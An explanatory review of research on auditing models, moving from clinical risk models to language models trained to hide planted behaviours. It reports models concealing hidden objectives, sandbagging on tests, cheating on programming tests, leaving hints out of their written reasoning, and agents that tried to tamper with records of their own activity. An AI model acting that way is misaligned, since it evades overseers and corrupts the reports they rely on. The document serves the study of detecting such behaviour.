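Most of the failures were small jumps that GPT-6 Astra reported, one after another, in the risk predicted by the boosting machines and the gradient-boosted trees. These models build their predictions from many splits such as "older than 71?", so the predicted risk jumps slightly up or down as a patient's age or blood pressure changes. The median jump was 0.15, which moves a 50% risk to 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. The prompt had asked only for features that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected, and few reviewers would care about a jump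 of 0.05.

The 60% figure therefore reflects poor judgement of what matters more than invention. Only 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The share was 9% for reports of steps and 55% for reports of reversals. At least 21 of the 22 reversals that passed were the planted ones, so when GPT-6 Astra reported that any other risk factor worked backwards, it was hardly ever right about the model's average behaviour.

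GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per audit of a clean model and 10.0 per audit of a flawed one. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 clean audits (88%) and in at least 69 of the 72 flawed ones (96%). Because these rates are so close, a report of a problem is almost no evidence of a serious flaw. If one model in ten had a flaw like the planted ones, such a report would raise the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 11%. The order of the list doesn't help much either, because in 11 of the clean audits, Liu and Yang could not find the first listed problem in the model.

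Other auditors have had trouble with clean models too. Nusrat and Nusrat had Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of five clean radiotherapy networks, and it gave an unforced, correct "no flaw" answer for only two. They concluded that an auditor that can't reliably say nothing is wrong can't be used to approve a model.

Still, anyone who can query the risk model can check a report of this kind without patient outcomes. For example, a program can test the claim that risk jumps at age 69 by submitting the same patient records with the age set to 68 and then to 70. Liu and Yang recommend having the language model propose problems and a program test each one before a person reads the list.

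### Why a simple script found every flaw

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to do the same audit, and it found all 24 planted flaws. It searched for groups of patients, defined by up to three conditions, whose log-odds differed by at least 0.5 from what their other inputs implied. It varied each continuous input, such as age, across its range and looked for jumps of at least 0.5. It also checked a list of ten established risk factors and reported any that lowered the average prediction, however slightly. This last check caught the reversal that GPT-6 Astra missed.

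The script had a large advantage because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors. The planted steps and subgroup shifts were also twice as large as its thresholds. None of its 45 reports failed the check, which was almost guaranteed because the script and the check used the same measures. Even with these advantages, an early version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial simulation, so Liu and Yang changed its search method before the real test.

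The script seems the better choice for an auditor who knows what kind of flaw to look for, since it is cheap and adds few false reports. GPT-6 Astra had to design its own search and decide which effects contradict medical knowledge. That ability would be more useful for finding an unfamiliar kind of flaw, but the study didn't include one.

### Whether access to the weights helps

Earlier the same month, Liu and Yang (*Computation, not weight access*, 2026) asked whether an auditor does better with white-box access. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained neural networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Each patient had ten clinical characteristics and ten laboratory values. The laboratory values were invented, so medical knowledge could not help an auditor find the relationship planted in them.

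One planted relationship added 0.9 to the log-odds for each unit of the third laboratory value, l₃, above 6, and had no effect below that. Another raised the risk only when two laboratory values were both high. The control networks had no planted relationship. A network might learn a relationship more weakly than it was planted, so Liu and Yang scored each surrogate against the network. For the first relationship, they measured the effect as the change in log-odds when l₃ goes from 5 to 9 minus the change when it goes from 1 to 5. (The planted relationship itself gives 2.7 − 0 = 2.7.) They counted the relationship as recovered if GPT-6 Astra's surrogate showed an effect in the right direction and at least half as large as the network's.

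With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 audits of networks that had one. In 27 of these the tool also gave it the weights, and in the other 12 it could only send queries. In the query-only audits, it estimated the effect at 0.97 to 1.10 times its true size in the network, about as accurately as in the audits with weights. Without the tool, reading the weights became unreliable on networks of a few thousand weights.

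The weights may have added so little because even the largest network takes only 20 numbers and returns one, and its output changes smoothly. GPT-6 Astra could send a whole batch of invented patients in each call. More inputs or more abrupt exceptions would make such a function harder to explore from outside, but more weights would not.

Liu and Yang also reproduced a flaw that could occur in real records. They trained a small network on data that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six audits, three with access to the network's weights and three without, and got the age limit almost exactly right. A simple exhaustive search also found the group, in less than a second, but it put the age limit at 70, which gave a Jaccard index of 0.53, just enough to count as a hit.

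The 21 audits of the control networks produced no false alarms, which looks very different from the stroke study. But the researchers counted a false alarm only if the surrogate showed an effect of at least 0.5 in one of the two places where other networks had a planted relationship. GPT-6 Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships in each control audit. These were small irregularities that the networks really contained, much like the small steps in the stroke models. The false-alarm rate in such studies thus depends heavily on what the researchers count as one.

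### Unannounced, small and rare flaws

Both studies made the flaws easier to find than they might be in practice. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra was prompted to report problems as subgroups, wrong directions or steps, the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted. People do worse without such hints. In the X-ray study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge image classifiers using explanations. Participants who knew what flaw to expect rejected the flawed models with only one of the explanation methods, and those who didn't know did not clearly reject them with any method.

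The planted flaws were also large. A shift of 1 log-odds can nearly halve a patient's predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest reversal. Li and colleagues similarly found that their automated auditor described weaker planted flaws less accurately than stronger ones.

Their auditor also had trouble with "or" rules. It identified both conditions in four of five models that required both (say, that a bench be wooden and on a beach), but in only one of five that accepted either. The researchers think it stopped looking after finding one condition.

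Rare triggers are even harder to find. In one test by Nusrat and Nusrat, Claude Opus 5.5 could send a radiotherapy network at most 150 requests. It found all five broader flaws but only one of three hidden triggers. A request drawn at random from the allowed ranges would hit the trigger about once in 400 tries, so 150 random requests would miss it about 69% of the time.

Finally, the stroke models had 25 inputs, gave an exact number for every query and had no memory. In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rebuild computer circuits from what they could observe at the pins. All the circuits had memory, and most had thousands of parts. GPT-6 Astra's version passed every hidden test in only 20 of 54 attempts. In one attempt, its copy of a network circuit passed 167 of 169 tests and failed the other two because the model had never tried a rare type of request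 that the original answers. Reproducing a whole circuit exactly is harder than finding one flaw, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. But an auditor can miss a flaw's trigger for the same reason, which is a concern when auditing language models because they accept almost any text as input.

### What is true of the model may not be true of patients

Some researchers also hope to learn something new about the world from models. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, suggested that a language model could study a readable prediction model and generate hypotheses about whatever the model predicts. Liu and Yang tested this idea in the stroke study. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that went beyond established medical knowledge, and Liu and Yang checked each one in the patients who joined the trial later.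 They counted a relationship as holding if it had the stated direction after adjustment for all 25 inputs and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

Only 68 of GPT-6 Astra's 601 candidate relationships held (11%). Relationships made by pairing random inputs and choosing a random direction held 6% of the time, and all 17 established relationships in the comparison held. A simple statistical scan of the original patients produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first removed the candidates that the original patients' data didn't support, the two rates were similar, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan. The scan had also found most of the relationships that survived from GPT-6 Astra's list, so studying the models added little to studying the data directly.

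A real but weak relationship can fail this test by chance, so the other 89% are not all false, but many are probably noise. A flexible model picks up accidental patterns in its training data, and an accurate description of the model includes those patterns. Retraining doesn't always expose them. In the simulated study, Liu and Yang trained three networks on different random samples from the same group of patients. All three contained an interaction between two laboratory values that was not in the formula used to generate the deaths.

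Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations could never close this gap on their own. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients, and tests of an explanation compare it with the model, but neither examines what caused the patients' outcomes. Suppose that stroke patients who had a brain scan before joining the trial survived more often, but only because hospitals with scanners also had more nurses. Even if a model used the scan to make good predictions, an auditor described that use correctly, and the relationship held in later patients, scanning more patients wouldn't save anyone.

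## Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

A bank could replace its form of twenty yes-or-no questions with a letter and let a language model decide who gets a loan. The form can be completed in 1,048,576 ways. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible letters of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but the model will respond to those too.

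The observer also has no list of factors to vary. A letter might influence the model through the applicant's name, a spelling mistake, the order of the sentences or a resemblance to something in the training data, and nobody can write down every such feature in advance. Without a list, the observer can't count the possible rules or work out how many queries would be enough.

A model may also give different verdicts on the same letter. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of 0 should remove the randomness, but *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that even then, identical reruns changed whether one model's answer was correct on 8% of questions. A verdict may therefore change by chance after an edit, so the observer has to compare verdict rates with and without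 the edit over many responses.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could uncover a language model's hidden objective. They gave a model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams investigate the model without being told what the objective was.

The model in the game had the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. People can't rate millions of answers, so chatbot developers commonly train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Reward models make systematic errors. If one gave extra credit to any recipe with chocolate in it, the chatbot could learn to add chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, such as soup.

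*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features that researchers can label and inspect. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only query the models couldn't identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

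Four teams are a small sample, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with language-model agents, which can start afresh each time, but they still had only a handful of models to audit.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

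The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them to conceal it. Half were trained only on examples of evasive answers. The other half were also trained on confessions marked as answers to avoid, which worked better. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

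The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With plain chat, the agent could give the model instructions, send messages and continue conversations, which is about what most companies' programming interfaces allow. Three other tools relied only on inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools gave the agent no advantage over plain chat until a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

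| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and one of the three tools, no helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |

The 58.0% is an average over very different models. On the document-trained models, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. The four groups are equal in size, so the average for the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. A model that has learned from documents about PRISM-4 may produce similar documents when it continues raw text. In that case the agent reads a description of the behaviour, which is much easier than inferring it from the model's decisions.

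User sampling worked in a similar way on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely revealed this, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version.

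AuditBench has no clean models as controls, so these percentages don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Tools that read internal states

The agent also tried several white-box tools. These work with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features. The logit lens translates them into the tokens the model seems to favour partway through its computation. Steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations, for example to make the model more honest.

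An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions that the other model had received, some asked yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and some asked for the words before or after a passage. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers change the oracle's own activation h to

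h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the model under audit, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any source have a similar effect.

In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, even though it had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way. But it often guesses wrong and rarely expresses doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the number it writes when asked how confident it is gives no useful signal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how oracles that have had further training can also develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the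 concept is absent.

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on the easiest models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and lowered success by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% across the 56 models.

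One success involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using plain chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 using prefilling with a helper, which required no access to activations.

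The conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest group. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced informative output and still didn't help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arises partly from how people judge tools. While developing their tools, the researchers had a language model check whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. That model had been given a description of the behaviour, which made clues much easier to recognise than they were for the agent.

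The agent often underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Petri, an automated auditing program, supplied summaries of 50 conversations with each model. Agents that read these summaries sent the model about a third as many messages of their own as agents with plain chat, and half of the agents with summaries used their messages to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Success with Petri fell to 30.9%, although it helped with a few behaviours. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

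Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more and more excited as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents took it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

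A more capable agent might avoid many of these mistakes, but it couldn't get much from a tool whose output contains little about the decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that several popular tools have this problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. The planted rules were decision trees that used one to four of the facts. They then gave a separate language model ten random inputs with a trained model's decisions, sometimes along with one tool's output for the same inputs, and asked it to state the rule. Another model used the stated rule to predict other decisions.

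For models that had learned to give no reasons, predictions from the ten examples alone were 75.0% correct. The best tool, relevance patching, raised this to 79.7%. It estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. A simpler method based on gradients estimates the same thing and reached 77.9%. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a tool that traces circuits (subsets of a network's components said to carry out one behaviour) gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts the input contained, whether or not the decision depended on them.

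The advantage of relevance patching was about ten points with three examples and shrank as the number of examples grew, so for these models white-box access partly substituted for more queries. The auditor also couldn't choose its inputs. If it could have changed one fact at a time, it might have needed the tool even less.

### What planting does to a model

How researchers plant a behaviour in a model can make it unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones on the first few tokens of random web pages. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the pages were unrelated to food. An agent given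 this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

Minder and colleagues suspected that a form of overfitting caused the traces, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, got less consistent results. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour much harder to find in two, made it much easier in two and made little difference in four.

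Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk much more easily after some methods than others, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models to imitate the first set's answers, which passed on the quirks, and the figure fell to 16.3%. They suggest this was because the new models never saw the odd training texts and so didn't pick up their traces.

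Planting rules in a model can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. Some could answer "yes" or "no" but could no longer give a reason. They planted the same rules again with a gentler method based on comparing better and worse answers. The logit lens then improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general abilities. The damage may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

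Training can also plant a behaviour by accident. A mistake in AuditBench's training data taught many of its models to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when they searched the agents' transcripts for unintended behaviours, then retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their program, CHIVE, relies on counterfactual tests, which change one thing in an input and check whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. It works in four steps:

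1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that identifies it in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

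In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

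The agent then renamed the inputs separately, which completed a two-factor factorial design. The table shows how often Gemma got the range wrong.

| | Second input called "min" | Second input renamed |
|---|---|---|
| First input called "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First input renamed | 17% | 3% |

Each name had little effect without the other. Names with a similar meaning, "upper" and "lower", produced the mistake 57% of the time. The agent also tested whether the surrounding code was the cause, but Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script. Adding a comment that explained what the two inputs really did only reduced the rate to 73%.

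This is good evidence that, in one prompt, names that suggest a range lead Gemma to misstate that range. It doesn't show how Gemma arrives at the mistake or whether the same names would mislead it in other programs. An investigation of this kind costs about two dollars.

### Whether the tools predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three white-box tools. They wrote claims such as "renaming the inputs would change how often this behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The gap is useful because rates from 30 responses are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between its rates in two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

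A language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain words. The scores below, for claims about Gemma, are the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

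| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did a night of automatic adjustments to the prompts.

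The predictor did use the tools, but they misled it about as often as they helped. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor became less confident that changing the default would matter, when in fact it did.

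The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, only three had such a link stated in the parts the predictor chose to read. When there was no sign of a link, the predictor tended to conclude that the edit wouldn't change the behaviour. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

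### Training models to predict their own answers

Karvonen and colleagues also used such claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its behaviour would change. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model's examples came from its investigations of itself, so finding them didn't require a stronger model.

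Both models became much better at predicting edits in conversations that they hadn't seen in training, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement carried over to conversations from Petri, which were very different from the training data, and to a setting with planted hints, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the model was asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely. When the hint was the user's own opinion and had changed the answer, it answered "yes" only 11% of the time.

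The training doesn't seem to give a model special insight into its own workings. Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama learned to predict itself, and vice versa. Both probably learned general patterns about which edits matter, which an outside observer could also learn.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific edits and were often wrong.

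### From planted to natural behaviour

The same kinds of tools helped with planted behaviour in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can search for it. The cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, along with hundreds of other words that had no effect, so nothing was out of place.

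The two kinds of test are also harder to compare because they set different tasks. In AuditBench the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while in CHIVE it already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. A tool might be good at suggesting ideas and bad at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that coming up with ideas is the hard part. They took four published cases in which a white-box tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. The first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time in every case. But somebody had already noticed those behaviours, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not yet have a behaviour to describe.

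Some planted models may be quite realistic. A saboteur who wanted a model to favour one country would probably train it much as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and might leave similar traces. Results from planted models should carry over better to such sabotage than to habits a model picks up gradually from ordinary training. But a saboteur who knew about the traces could avoid many of them by having a fresh model imitate the first one.

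Editing the prompt and counting the responses works the same way however a behaviour got into the model, so this method seems the most likely to carry over. But it only works for behaviours that appear often enough to count. CHIVE investigates only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it would probably miss a hidden objective that affects one conversation in ten thousand, or one that a model suppresses when it recognises a test.

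## Asking the system to explain itself

Testing a single guess about a language model's rule can take dozens of responses, while asking the model takes seconds. If a bank's language model rejects a loan letter, the bank can ask why and get a fluent answer. But that answer is another output of the same black box. The model learned to write explanations that people find reasonable, and the factors it names may not be the ones that affected its decision. The bank therefore has to check the explanation as it would any other stated rule. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people's explanations of their own decisions.

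### How people explain their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best-quality pair from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

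Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually can't observe the process that leads to their choices. They explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, such as the knit or weave of the stockings they chose, and an outsider with the same ideas about stockings would come up with the same cause. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

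Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Five factors varied: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such factors would influence them. The researchers worked out each factor's real effect by comparing the ratings with and without it. The table shows the correlations.

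| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people have a good idea of what ought to count. The outsiders were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98.

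Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. People may also have been right that something else mattered more. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". This doubled, from 10% to 20%, the share who later gave target words such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have named a real cause, since half of those answers would have come up anyway. The researchers also asked their questions afterwards, so the studies don't rule out accurate reports in other conditions, such as when people pay attention to their thinking as it happens. Other psychologists have defended verbal reports as valuable data when researchers combine them with other evidence.

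The correlations in the table are also rough, because each compares averages for only five factors. But the close match between readers and outsiders is hard to explain if the readers had much information that the outsiders lacked.

### The hint test

Researchers can test a language model's explanations in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers':

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
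2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the prompt contained multiple-choice examples whose first option was always correct. Models followed this pattern on new questions but generally gave other reasons for their answers. In one case, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It explained that the phrase refers to football's 18-yard box when the examples had no pattern, but when they did, it called the sentence implausible and suggested that the phrase came from another sport.

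Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, called a chain of thought, can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of these settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time, so an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed a rule that determined nearly every answer.

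These rates need a correction for chance, because models answer partly at random. Suppose a model picks option B in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. The hint accounts for about 50 of the 60 answers. If 20 of those 60 explanations mention the hint, the corrected rate is 20/50 (40%) rather than 20/60 (33%).

Nisbett and Wilson did the same calculation for their eight target words and got ratios from 0% to 244%. A ratio above 100% means more people reported being influenced than the word pairs could have influenced. So a model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it.

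Another limit of the test is that it can measure an explanation only when the model follows the hint, and recent models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model that ignores every planted hint might still give misleading reasons for its ordinary decisions.

### When the reasoning isn't in the text

A chain of thought can leave out much more than a hint if the model can solve a problem without writing down the steps, or can control what it writes. Recent models have become better at both.

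The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

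These tests measure whether models can leave things out when told to. AISI has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use, without being told. Written reasoning can still be revealing. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and that their reasoning showed this openly.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of these trends. It found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, predicts more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Developers want better base models for other reasons, so the ability will probably keep growing. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control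 over its written reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were poor at controlling their reasoning and that further training after the base stage made them worse at it. The November study calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that the written reasoning of more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

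Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had taught a model to hide things from a monitor. The reasoning became more revealing in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't practise deceiving one. But reasoning can predict an answer without giving its cause. If a professor's opinion leads a model to choose B, and the model writes a page of other arguments for B, a reader can predict the answer and still not know about the professor.

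### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions, which doesn't require a hint. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same data, who differs in one or two facts. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first will say about this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

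(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where each A is the share of correct guesses. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%.

In a test of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, self-explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' criteria.

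To test whether that information came from self-knowledge, they replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models' own explanations, for example, scored 35.9%, and the replacements scored 31.7%. The replacements provided about 90% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to how the first model had reached its answer.

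Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs. But a model that takes chest pain unusually seriously may express that view in its explanation and apply it again to the next patient. Its explanation would then be more useful than another model's, even if the model had no access to the process behind its first answer.

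Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so a single counterfactual test refuted a principle that had sounded like a complete rule.

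### What models know about their own tendencies

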